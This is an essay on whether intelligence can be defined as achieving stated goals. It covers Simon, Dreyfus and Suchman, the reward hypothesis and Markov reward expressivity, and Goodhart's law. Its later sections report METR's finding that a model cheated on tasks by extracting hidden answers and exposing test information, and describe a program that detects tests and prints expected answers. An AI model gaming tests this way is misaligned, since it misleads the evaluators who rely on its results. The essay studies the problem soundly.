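An architect designing an original house has no definite test for whether it is good. Nobody could list in advance all the structures and materials the architect might consider, and Simon's partial list includes geodesic domes, ice and camel hides. The client mentions a number of rooms and a budget, and Simon says the architect multiplies the budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Drawings and models don't fully predict how the building will behave either, and Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked.

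Composing music is similar. Simon drew on Walter Reitman, who had written the first long discussion of such problems and had studied a composer thinking aloud while writing a fugue. The main requirement at the start was that the piece be a fugue, and the composer generated the other requirements while writing it.

In chess, anyone who knows the rules can check for mate, but a player has to choose moves long before mate is in sight. The best move is well defined in principle, because a player could find it by working through every possible continuation, but there are far too many to do so. A program instead picks the move that scores highest on some approximate measure, and that move can still lose the game. Simon thought it was hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised for a problem solver. If he was right,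 the goal assumption looked safe in early AI partly because researchers had formalised the problems before the programs started.

### Simon's reply

Simon thought AI could cope with this. His architect divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, and the structure into supports, roofing, cladding and utilities. When she reaches the heating system, she remembers or looks up that it should keep the house at 70 degrees when the temperature outside is 5 below zero, and how quickly heat escapes through the walls. This gives her a small problem with a definite test. Simon proposed that a program could do the same by alternating between two processes. A problem solver like GPS works on the current small problem, and a second process recognizes familiar features and retrieves further requirements and options from a large memory.

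He found the same pattern in an old account of how the British Admiralty designed battleships. The First Sea Lord and his assistant described in general terms the speed, range, weapons and armour they wanted. Specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes and signalling then worked on their own parts, and about fourteen departments helped to settle the details.

Simon admitted that the parts may not fit together. A later decision can undo an earlier one without the architect noticing, and some requirements may never come to mind. The order of work also matters. An architect who begins with the façade will produce a different kind of house from one who begins with the arrangement of rooms.

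All this answers the claim that machines can't work on ill-structured problems well, but it does little to defend the goal assumption, which requires that someone can state the goal before the work begins, because Simon's architect states most of her goals during the work. Nearly twenty years later, Pirolli (1992), in *Knowledge and Processes in Design*, still counted finding and reformulating goals as part of the design task.

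A weaker assumption still holds, that the architect is working on something precise at any given moment. But precise tests for the parts don't give us a test for the whole. At the Admiralty, the specialists' requirements overlapped and conflicted, and officials held conferences to find the compromises that would least reduce the value of the ship. They could have skipped the conferences if they had had a rule for how much armour a knot of speed was worth. The weaker assumption also doesn't help us compare two architects, because each will have met many requirements that the other never considered, and a definition like Legg and Hutter's requires scoring both on the same tasks.

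In the same year as Simon's paper, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, described problems that are even harder to treat in this way. They called them "wicked", in contrast to "tame" problems such as solving an equation. Poverty was one of their examples. Someone who thinks poverty comes from a shortage of jobs will try to create jobs, while someone who traces it to poor schooling will want to change the schools. The way a planner states the problem therefore largely determines the solution. A planner also never finishes solving a wicked problem, but stops when time or money runs out. And a city can't build a motorway as a trial and then remove it at no cost.

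An architect's client can say whether she likes the house once she has moved in, but the inhabitants of a city have different interests and may disagree about whether a plan worked even when they agree on what happened. Dividing the problem into parts doesn't help much, because people who disagree about what the problem is will divide it differently. An official can easily set a precise target, such as halving the number of households below a certain income, but people will still disagree about whether it is the right one.

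### Dreyfus on facts and needs

Simon's architect can look up her requirements because somebody has stored them as facts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of a book from 1972, denied that stored facts could ever be enough for everyday understanding. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A programmer who wants a computer to work by rules must give it facts that mean the same thing in every situation.
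2. In ordinary life, what a fact means depends on the situation.
3. The computer therefore needs a way to recognise the situation. If it works by rules, it has to do this from further facts, and their meaning depends on a wider situation.
4. This regress would stop only if some facts had the same significance for people in every situation, and no facts do.
5. So nobody can reproduce everyday human understanding by giving a computer facts and rules.

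Dreyfus illustrated the dependence on situations with an example from McCarthy, who had treated "I am at home" as a condition that holds or fails in a given state of the world. A man can be at home while standing in his back garden, and he can be inside a house he has bought but not yet furnished without being at home. To illustrate the regress, Dreyfus imagined a program looking for eyes in a picture. Two dots are eyes only if they belong to a face. But to find the face, the program must tell its features from the shadows, which it can do only if it already expects to find faces in a scene of that kind. The problem may be simpler for animals, since Dreyfus says that a red spot always means to a stickleback that it is time to mate.

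If Dreyfus is right, even the goals in GPS are less precise than they look. It is unclear, for example, whether a boy playing in the school yard on a Sunday meets the goal "son at school."

The claim about the regress seems the weakest part of the argument. Perhaps no fact has the same significance in every situation, but a program might still do well with facts that keep their significance in nearly all of them, and people misread situations too. Minsky guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and invited anyone who doubted this to multiply the figure by ten. Dreyfus replied that with a store of that size, it becomes difficult to find the relevant pieces in a reasonable time. This is a serious practical problem, but it does not prove that this kind of AI is impossible. Dreyfus himself wrote in 1992 that nobody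 had proved that, and that the approach had instead reached a dead end.

He also argued that human needs differ from a list of objectives, even a prioritized one. A machine's objective has to be specific, while a person's concerns need to be only as specific as the situation demands. And when people feel a need, they often don't know at first what they need.

Suppose Maria feels restless on a Sunday afternoon. She makes tea, and she turns the television on and off again. Her sister rings, they talk for an hour, and Maria realises that she had been lonely. She recognised the need when the call met it. She had no description of what she wanted, so she couldn't have compared the tea, the television and the call with one.

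In a way, Maria had the test that McCarthy asked for, since she could tell when she had found the solution she needed. But she could not have written the test down, and nobody else could have run it for her.

A defender of the goal assumption could reply that Maria had a goal she could have stated, which was to stop feeling restless. But a sleeping pill would also have achieved that, without giving her what she needed. The goal that best fits her afternoon is the one she could state only at the end of it. Dreyfus granted that many human goals are quite explicit. The goal assumption is supposed to cover intelligent behaviour in general, though, so it is doubtful if even a fair number of goals can't be stated in advance.

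### Suchman's photocopier

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, questioned a closely related idea in her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*. Many AI researchers thought of a plan as a list of steps that produces the action when someone carries it out. Suchman thought plans were resources for action. They help people prepare for an action or explain it afterwards, but they don't determine what people do from moment to moment. A canoeist may plan her route through a stretch of rapids, but once she is in the water she responds to the currents and may abandon the plan.

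Suchman filmed first-time users of a large photocopier with a computerised help system. They worked in pairs so that they would talk to each other about what they were doing. The system's designers had given it a plan for each kind of copying job. It could detect only a few things, such as a raised cover or a pressed button, and it treated these as steps in the plan. It couldn't detect what the users said or their puzzled looks. When it displayed an instruction for a second time, users couldn't always tell whether they should repeat the step for the next page or had done it wrong. At other times the sensors registered a mistake as the correct step, and the system went on to the next instruction.

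This is good evidence that the machine's plan was a poor guide to what the users were doing. It is much weaker evidence about goals, because Suchman had given the users their task and they knew from the start what copies they were supposed to make. She also held that people often don't know precisely what outcome they want until they have begun to act. That claim agrees with what Simon wrote about architects, but the photocopier study doesn't really test it.

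### Systems that learn without rules

Defenders of symbolic AI used to ask Dreyfus what could produce intelligent behaviour if not rules and symbols. He and his brother Stuart first suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, an idea he later called vague and implausible. By 1992 he had a better answer in neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the inputs lead to the right outputs. A programmer can train such a network to recognise chairs without defining a chair, by giving it many pictures labelled to show which ones contain chairs.

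Neural networks have since done many things that Dreyfus thought programs could not do. He sorted intelligent activities into four kinds. For the last kind, which included translation, riddles and recognition of distorted patterns, his table lists the available programs as "None". He also quoted Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a critic of machine translation, on the sentence "The box was in the pen". In a story about a little boy looking for his toy box, the pen is obviously a playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out. Dreyfus thought the example was unfortunate but the point was sound. Current language models routinely handle such sentences.

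Dreyfus seems to have been right about rules and much too pessimistic about computers. A neural network avoids his regress because it doesn't have to identify the situation before it interprets the facts. Each part of the input can affect how the network processes every other part.

Training a neural network requires a precise objective. A translation network, for example, may be trained to give a higher probability to translations that people have written. Its builders can state this objective in full before they start. But they want good translations, and they have only collected examples without writing down what makes a translation good. Dreyfus remarked that a trained network handles new cases by extrapolating in ways that "the designer hopes" are appropriate. Learning from examples therefore reduces the need to specify the goal, but it doesn't show that anyone could specify it.

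It also helps with something missing from Simon's account. He wrote in 1973 that existing programs lacked a very large memory of information that could keep changing the problem as the work went on. Large language models come fairly close to having one. Someone can ask a model for the plan of a small house and get one that includes a bathroom with a door, though she mentioned neither. When she sees the plan, she may realise that she wants the kitchen at the back, and ask for it. At the beginning, she could have stated little more than that she wanted a small house.

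### Choosing what to aim at

An agent also has to get its goals from somewhere. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter's definition ignores this. They argue that to define a goal is to define a problem, and that general intelligence starts earlier, when an agent forms or identifies the problem. They reject as absurd the idea of avoiding this difficulty with a universal goal that includes every possible goal, because whatever the agent did to achieve some of these goals would defeat others. An agent therefore needs particular goals before it can act intelligently, and they think arriving at those goals may take a kind of intelligence that the definition overlooks.

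They are clearly right that seeing the problem can be the clever part. Suppose the tenants of a building complain that the lift is slow. One engineer fits a faster motor. Another notices that people are bored while they wait, and puts a mirror in the lobby. Most people would admire the second engineer more, because she saw a different problem. But both engineers wanted the complaints to stop. Finding a better problem was a means to that end, so she can get credit for it under a definition based on success at goals. The objection is much stronger for final goals, which an agent doesn't pursue for the sake of anything else.

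The usual reply is that ends and means are separate questions, so a poisoner can be brilliant despite having a wicked goal. David Hume held in the eighteenth century that reason can tell people how to get what they want, but not what to want in the first place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Dreyfus quotes the psychologist N. S. Sutherland, who thought one could imagine systems that behave intelligently without hunger, thirst or other human drives.

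That seems right about the poisoner. A harder case is a man who spends forty years ingeniously collecting as many left shoes as he can. Many people would call him a fool. If he would rather have done something else with his life, he has failed by his own standards, and the definition can explain why he was foolish. But if he wanted only left shoes, calling him a fool probably just expresses a low opinion of his goal.

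Separating ends from means works best for an agent whose final goals are already fixed. Weinbaum and Veitas are more interested in agents whose goals take shape gradually, through their dealings with the world and with one another. A baby, for example, doesn't start with a list of final goals and then learn to talk in order to achieve them. Weinbaum and Veitas call the process that forms an agent and its goals "open-ended intelligence", and they admit that nobody can ever speak of this concept clearly. That is a serious drawback in a definition. It may be better to call the process development and keep the word "intelligence" for an ability that comes out of it.

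Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Definitions of human-level AI therefore always depend on somebody's view of which goals are worthwhile. OpenAI's charter, for instance, refers to systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Another proposal is to test whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months. The coffee test requires a machine to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee.

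Distinguishing ends from means doesn't remove this difficulty. Even someone who wants to measure only how well a system finds means has to decide which ends to test it on, because a system that can make the million might not be able to make the coffee. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid this decision by including every computable environment, but they faced it again when they had to choose a reference machine. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard such choices as a flaw, but want people to make them openly because others may reasonably disagree. For example, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. By that measure, a machine that could look after an elderly parent would get credit only because some people are paid to do the same work.

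## Whether every goal can be expressed as a number to maximise

Whoever chooses a goal for an agent must also express it in a form the agent can use. Legg and Hutter used rewards, as does the field of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This approach works for goals in general only if rewards can express all of them.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that every goal can be expressed as a number to maximise, an idea now called the reward hypothesis. In his words, quoted in Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is "well thought of" as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". A scalar is a single number, and the expected value of the total is its average over everything that might happen. For example,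 a reward of −1 for every minute on the road expresses the goal of getting to work quickly.

In 2021 Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, published a more ambitious thesis in "Reward is enough". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes its claim that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as "subserving the maximization of reward". On this view, an agent that maximises even a simple reward in a rich enough environment would develop perception, language and other abilities in the process.

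The reward hypothesis is about how to express goals, and it could be true even if "Reward is enough" is false. Perhaps a reward can express the goal of translating Tolstoy well, but no learner that starts from nothing ever gets much of it. Conversely, a reward for finding food might lead an agent to develop memory and cunning even if no reward could express the goal of being merciful.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that "Reward is enough" is too vague to mean much, and that Silver and his colleagues repeat the claim instead of offering specific evidence. The complaint seems fair, since a supporter can explain an animal's good memory by saying it helped the animal get food, and a poor memory by saying that remembering wasn't worth the effort. The thesis would be easier to test if it predicted which abilities appear under which rewards. Glukhov (2022) argues in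 *Reward is not enough* that maximising reward fails to explain knowledge, language and imitation, among other things. Large language models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text, without collecting rewards for acting in an environment, but this shows only that there is another way to acquire some of these abilities.

*Reward is enough* also relies on something close to the reward hypothesis. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) points out that by reward Silver and his colleagues mean a single number, which they think can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues write that the reward hypothesis would matter a great deal if McCarthy was right to define intelligence in terms of achieving goals, because anyone who completely solved reinforcement learning would then have solved AI.

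### Four conditions on preferences

To find out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds, Bowling and colleagues needed a definition of a goal that didn't mention reward. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a record of everything the agent observes and does. The preferences also covered lotteries, such as a coin toss between two histories.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had already worked out when numbers can represent preferences between lotteries. If, and only if, somebody's preferences meet four conditions, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, therefore compare rewards to expressions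 in a language, in that a reward of 7 means nothing until somebody says which preferences it stands for.

Completeness requires that, for any two outcomes, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who is equally happy with an apple and a banana meets this condition. But suppose Priya has places at a music college and a medical school and prefers neither, even when the medical school offers her an extra £100. If she had been indifferent, the £100 would have made her prefer the medical school. She is therefore not indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete.

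Transitivity requires that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. For example, someone who prefers trains to buses and buses to walking should prefer trains to walking. Bowling and colleagues say that no coherent goal can involve circular preferences. But a milder violation of transitivity is quite reasonable. A man who takes his coffee without sugar can't taste a single grain. If we line up several thousand cups, each with one grain more than the last, he will like every cup as much as its neighbour but still prefer the first to the last. An engineer could avoid this violation by counting the grains, even though the man doesn't care about grains.

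Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. If Tom prefers chocolate to bananas and bananas to apples, there must be some chance of chocolate, with an apple otherwise, that he would find exactly as good as a banana. But suppose A is an afternoon with ice cream, B is an afternoon without it, and C is the death of a child. The child's mother might reject every such lottery because she thinks no risk of death, however small, is worth an ice cream. Yet she probably accepts a small risk of death when she drives her child to the shop to buy one, so it's unclear how many people have preferences that violate continuity.

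Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. If Tom prefers a banana to an apple, he should also prefer a coin toss between a banana and chocolate to a coin toss between an apple and chocolate. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case against this. Many people would take £1 million for certain over a ticket with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them would also take a 10 per cent chance of £5 million over an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. If $u(x)$ is the utility of $x$ million pounds, and the utility of nothing is 0, then the first choice implies

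$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5), \quad \text{so} \quad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$$

while the second implies $0.10\,u(5) > 0.11\,u(1)$. No utilities can satisfy both. The choices still make sense to many people, because someone who ends up with nothing after turning down a certain million has a lot to regret.

Psychologists have found many other ways in which people depart from these conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave in pursuit of a goal is a separate matter from whether the goal can be expressed. This reply covers mistakes, such as choosing badly in a hurry, but not Priya's case, because she hasn't made a mistake.

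### Adding up over time

The four conditions are enough to give an agent a reward if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward for a step is the amount by which it changes the utility of the history. If the utility of Tom's day was 5 before dinner and is 8 afterwards, his reward for dinner is 3. But the agent and the person rewarding it may both be unable to remember that much or calculate the result. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

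Bowling and colleagues found the extra condition that preferences have to meet before a Markov reward can represent them. They call it temporal γ-indifference. Take any two histories, and put the same step $t$ in front of both. The condition says that this multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step but not on the two histories. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are rewards and factors for which expected utility represents the preferences and

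$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history that starts with step $t$ and continues with $h$, $r(t)$ is the reward for the step, and an empty history has a utility of 0. A factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less, and a factor of 0 means that nothing after the step counts at all.

When the factor is 1, the condition rules out caring about which of two histories is delayed. Suppose the step is a day stuck at an airport. One coin toss gives Ben either the airport followed by a week in Rome, or a week at home straight away. Another gives him either the airport followed by a week at home, or a week in Rome straight away. Both tosses offer an even chance of Rome and an even chance of the airport, so the condition requires him to be indifferent between them.

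A reasonable person can easily violate the new condition. For example, Leila prefers curry to pasta for dinner, unless she had curry for lunch. Adding a curry lunch before both dinners reverses her preference, and no factor between 0 and 1 can do that. Her preferences could still meet all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

The theorem therefore identifies what people's goals would have to be like for the reward hypothesis to be true of them, but doesn't settle whether they are like that. It also depends on how one interprets the hypothesis. For tasks with no fixed end, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its results are at least as good from some point onwards, however long that takes. Abel and Ho note that this is one natural choice among others.

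The theorem also addresses only whether a suitable reward exists, not whether anyone could write it down. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for constructing the reward, but it needs the preferences as input. Maria, who recognised what she needed only when her sister rang, might have preferences that meet all five conditions and still be unable to tell anyone what they are. The goal assumption requires somebody to be able to state the goal in advance, so the existence of a reward isn't enough to support it.

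### Driving on the same side

Some simple tasks have no Markov reward. Suppose a self-driving car goes back and forth between High Street and Mill Lane, and can keep left or right in each. Its owner doesn't mind which side it uses as long as it uses the same side in both streets. The state is everything the car takes into account when it acts, which here is just the street it is in.

The car has four possible policies, since it can keep left or right in each of the two streets. Suppose the rewards make it optimal to keep left in both streets and also optimal to keep right in both. Then keeping left and keeping right are both optimal actions in each street. A car that keeps left in High Street and right in Mill Lane therefore takes an optimal action in each street, so this policy is optimal too, although the car's owner doesn't want it.

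Some algebra shows that a looser ranking is impossible as well. The value of a policy is the sum of what the car earns in High Street and what it earns in Mill Lane. If $V(LR)$ is the value of keeping left in High Street and right in Mill Lane, and so on, then

$$V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)$$

because each side of the equation includes the earnings from both actions in both streets. The two matching policies therefore can't both be better than the two mismatched ones.

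*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) introduced this counterexample. In their version, the agent must take opposite actions in the two states, which is the same problem with the action labels swapped in one state. They say that changing how the agent moves between the states, or how much later rewards count, doesn't solve the problem. A similar task is to keep moving across a grid in the same direction, where any direction is allowed.

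The car's owner could reward it for keeping left, and she would be happy with how it drove. But that reward expresses a narrower goal than hers, because she would also accept the car keeping right in both streets, and under that reward this would count as a failure.

Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to a few contrived cases, though randomly chosen policies are probably a poor guide to what people want from machines. The researchers also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

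The usual solution is to give the car a memory. If the state includes the side it used in the last street, its owner can give it a reward of 1 whenever it uses that side again. A car that always keeps left or always keeps right then earns 1 at every step after the first, and a car that alternates earns nothing. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach, and Bowling and colleagues agree that it resolves the counterexample. Including Leila's lunch in the state would also help her. Abel and Ho describe work from 2025 that adds a running total to the state, so that an agent can aim to keep the total within a certain range, as a family does with its budget.

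Adding memory, however, can greatly increase how much the car has to learn. Remembering one choice between left and right doubles the number of states, and remembering the last twenty multiplies it by more than a million. The car may have to learn what to do in each of them. Somebody also has to work out in advance what it should remember. If it remembers everything, the reward hypothesis holds for any goal that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but the hypothesis is much less interesting. Researchers like Markov rewards partly because they measure how good the latest step was without a complete record of what came before.

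Memory doesn't help with another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples. Suppose the owner wants a car that would keep right in France, but the car will never leave England. No reward can distinguish this car from one that would keep left in France, because both will have the same experiences. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal has to be about outcomes, and that the outcomes here are identical. They also object to defining goals by policies, because an agent whose goal is to follow a certain policy only has to carry it out, which takes little intelligence.

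Abel and Ho illustrate the advantage of working with goals by imagining a rat in two situations. In one it wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and in the other it wants the big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averages its best routes for the two situations, it might go straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. It can get all three if it combines the goals first and then plans a new route.

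People care about what would happen in situations that never arise. Someone may value a friend because he would help her in a disaster, even if none ever happens. The behaviour assumption counts what a system would do as well as what it does, but a reward that depends on experience can't reflect a disposition that the system never exercises. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study what they call modal tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. One example is exploring a building while always being able to get back to the entrance. They find that Markov rewards can't express most of these tasks.

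### Values on different scales

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) include the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that they think the field has accepted too easily. They admit that "dogma" is an unfair word for it, because Sutton proposed it as a hypothesis and it has led to a lot of useful work. The other two are that learning ends when the agent finds a solution and that researchers should concentrate on environments. They call the focus on environments a "behaviourist view" and want to balance it with more attention to agents, because the field has standard mathematical models of environments but no standard model of an agent.

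One objection to the reward hypothesis concerns completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be ranked. It draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can only be greater than a billiard ball in some respect, such as length or mass. The same may be true of comparing happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with a good breakfast, but anyone who writes a reward function has to put them on the same scale.

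No pair of numbers can represent Priya's attitude to her two options. Equal numbers would mean she is indifferent between them, and unequal numbers would mean she prefers one, but neither is true of her.

Priya will have to choose in the end, but her choice need not show which place she values more. She may choose music, knowing that medicine would have been just as reasonable, without having discovered that music is better. A machine that chose for her could use any of a range of numbers without doing anything she would object to. That may be all an engineer needs, but it falls short of the reward hypothesis, which is that a reward can capture what her goal is. The mathematician Robert Aumann criticised completeness in 1962 and developed a version of utility theory without it.

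Having several values is not a problem in itself. Bowling and colleagues discuss a taxi that should be safe, punctual and economical, and its owner could give each of these a weight and add them up. A harder case is a goal that maximises one thing while keeping another within a limit. Suppose a taxi company wants to save as many minutes as possible, on average, while keeping the average risk at 1 or less:

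| Route | Minutes saved | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 2 |
| Ring road | 4 | 1 |
| Back streets | 0 | 0 |

The company prefers always using the ring road to always using the motorway, because the motorway breaks the limit. Now suppose the taxi tosses a coin before each journey and takes the back streets on heads. The policy that uses the ring road on tails saves 2 minutes on average, with an average risk of 0.5, while the policy that uses the motorway on tails saves 5 minutes, with an average risk of exactly 1. Both policies are within the limit, so the company now prefers the one with the motorway. Mixing in the back streets has reversed its preference, which violates independence.

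The best policy is to toss a coin between the motorway and the back streets, but no reward for individual journeys can make the taxi follow it. A mixture of routes scores the average of their rewards, so it can never score higher than the best single route. If the company subtracts 5 minutes for each unit of risk, the motorway and the back streets both score 0, so the taxi has no reason to toss a coin rather than take the motorway every time. With a smaller penalty it will always take the motorway, and with a larger one it will always take the back streets.

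Limits on averages, like the company's, are common. Governments limit the average emissions of a car maker's fleet, for example. The company's goal may still seem odd, since a passenger on the motorway faces the full risk whatever happens on other journeys.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, think that the needs of living things have this structure. A body has to keep its temperature and acidity within bounds rather than maximise either. They grant that having many such needs doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula could combine them, and the state could include anything that changes their relative importance. The hypothesis runs into difficulty when these needs are treated as limits on averages, as in the taxi example.

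They also argue that completeness fails for evolution, because nothing ranks grass above or below grasshoppers. This is less convincing. Evolution has no preferences, and an individual grasshopper might be able to rank its possible actions even if nothing ranks the species.

Some researchers have responded to these difficulties by replacing the single number. One option is to give the agent several separate rewards. Bowling and colleagues accept that this can express more, but point out that it means giving up at least one of their conditions. Another option is to rank goals strictly, so that a less important goal matters only when the more important ones are tied. This would suit the mother who won't risk her child's life for an ice cream. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for goals of this kind.

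*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and proposes eliminating the reward function, mainly for practical reasons. In a long video game such as Zelda, a player has to reach many smaller goals in the right order, and the paper argues that maximising reward makes an agent's solutions hard to interpret. A reward could express the goal of finishing the game and still be a poor way to organise the steps towards it.

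Abel and Ho treat rewards as one of several languages for expressing goals. Others include programs that calculate rewards and descriptions like those GPS used, which a situation either fits or doesn't. They remark that much of the history of rewards has had little to do with how many goals rewards can express. Markov rewards became popular largely because they work well with efficient methods of planning and learning.

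## Whether a measure of success captures the goal

Even when a number could express a goal perfectly, somebody still has to produce the number. Suppose a hospital manager's goal is for emergency patients to get help quickly. Her score is the average time between a patient's arrival and first contact with a nurse. Her procedure for calculating it is to have a receptionist enter the time each patient arrives and a nurse enter the time of first contact.

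If a nurse starts walking round the waiting room to greet new arrivals, the average falls to four minutes, although nobody gets help any sooner. The score no longer matches the goal, even though the procedure still measures it correctly. A different problem arises if the receptionist is so busy that she enters patients half an hour late. The score is still sensible, but the procedure measures it inaccurately. A second receptionist would fix the late entries but not the problem with the greetings.

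Measuring whether a system has achieved its goal requires a score that matches the goal and a procedure that determines the score accurately.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy is a score that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to become a worse guide to the goal once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point in 1975 about attempts to control the money supply.

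In the hospital, the proxy got worse because a nurse changed her behaviour to improve it. But a proxy can also fail when nobody reacts to it, just because somebody selects for it very strongly. Suppose a programmer has a machine write the same program many times and keeps the version that passes the most of her 100 tests. She wants a program that handles her customers' requests. Each attempt has one of three results:

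- With a probability of 89.9 per cent, the program is mediocre. It passes 50 tests and handles 50 per cent of requests.
- With a probability of 10 per cent, it is good. It passes 90 tests and handles 90 per cent of requests.
- With a probability of 0.1 per cent, it contains a trick that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. It passes all 100 tests and handles no requests.

If she makes $n$ attempts, the chance that none of them contains the trick is $0.999^n$, and the chance that all of them are mediocre is $0.899^n$. The version she keeps will therefore handle, on average, this percentage of requests:

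$$90\,(0.999^n - 0.899^n) + 50 \cdot 0.899^n$$

| Attempts | Average tests passed by the version she keeps | Average percentage of requests it handles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 54 |
| 10 | 76 | 75 |
| 100 | 91 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 |

The tests work very well for judging a program picked at random, because they mislead her only one time in a thousand. But when she uses the same tests to pick the best of ten thousand programs, the one she picks almost certainly contains the trick.

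Some proxies fail less badly. If a teacher's marks are off by a few points at random, the pupil with the highest mark in a group of a thousand is usually better than the pupil with the highest mark in a group of ten, though probably not as good as her mark suggests. In chess, there is no gap between the measure and the goal to exploit, because checkmate is the goal itself.

### Cheating on METR's tasks

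METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

METR (2026) could not get a firm figure for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it submitted work containing code that exposed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

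METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting these attempts as successes raises the estimate to over 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

A teacher who catches a pupil copying an answer has the same choice. She can give no marks, give full marks because the answer is right, or leave the question out. Giving no marks makes sense if she wants pupils to do their own work. But if she wants to know how much mathematics the pupil understands, she learns very little from a copied answer. Leaving the question out then seems fairest, unless the pupil copied all the hard ones and only the easy ones are left. METR had this problem too, because without the cheating attempts it had no data for several of the long tasks that would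 have been most informative.

All three figures come from the same runs and differ only in how the runs were scored. Counting cheating as failure is a good way to measure how often the model will do a job as asked, but a much worse way to measure what it could do without cheating. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied instead on other test results, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

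### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model gets a description of a bug and the unfixed code, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. The goal of fixing the bug is fairly clear, and the share of problems solved is a natural score for it, so most of the difficulties come from how the test is carried out.

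OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests require details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8 per cent, the tests check for functionality that isn't in the description. In one of these cases, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model covers only one. Another 5.1 per cent have other flaws.

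OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model o3 had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts, so flaws are probably much rarer among the other 362. Still, the flawed 59.4 per cent of the 138 amount to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the whole set. If no model could solve any of these honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

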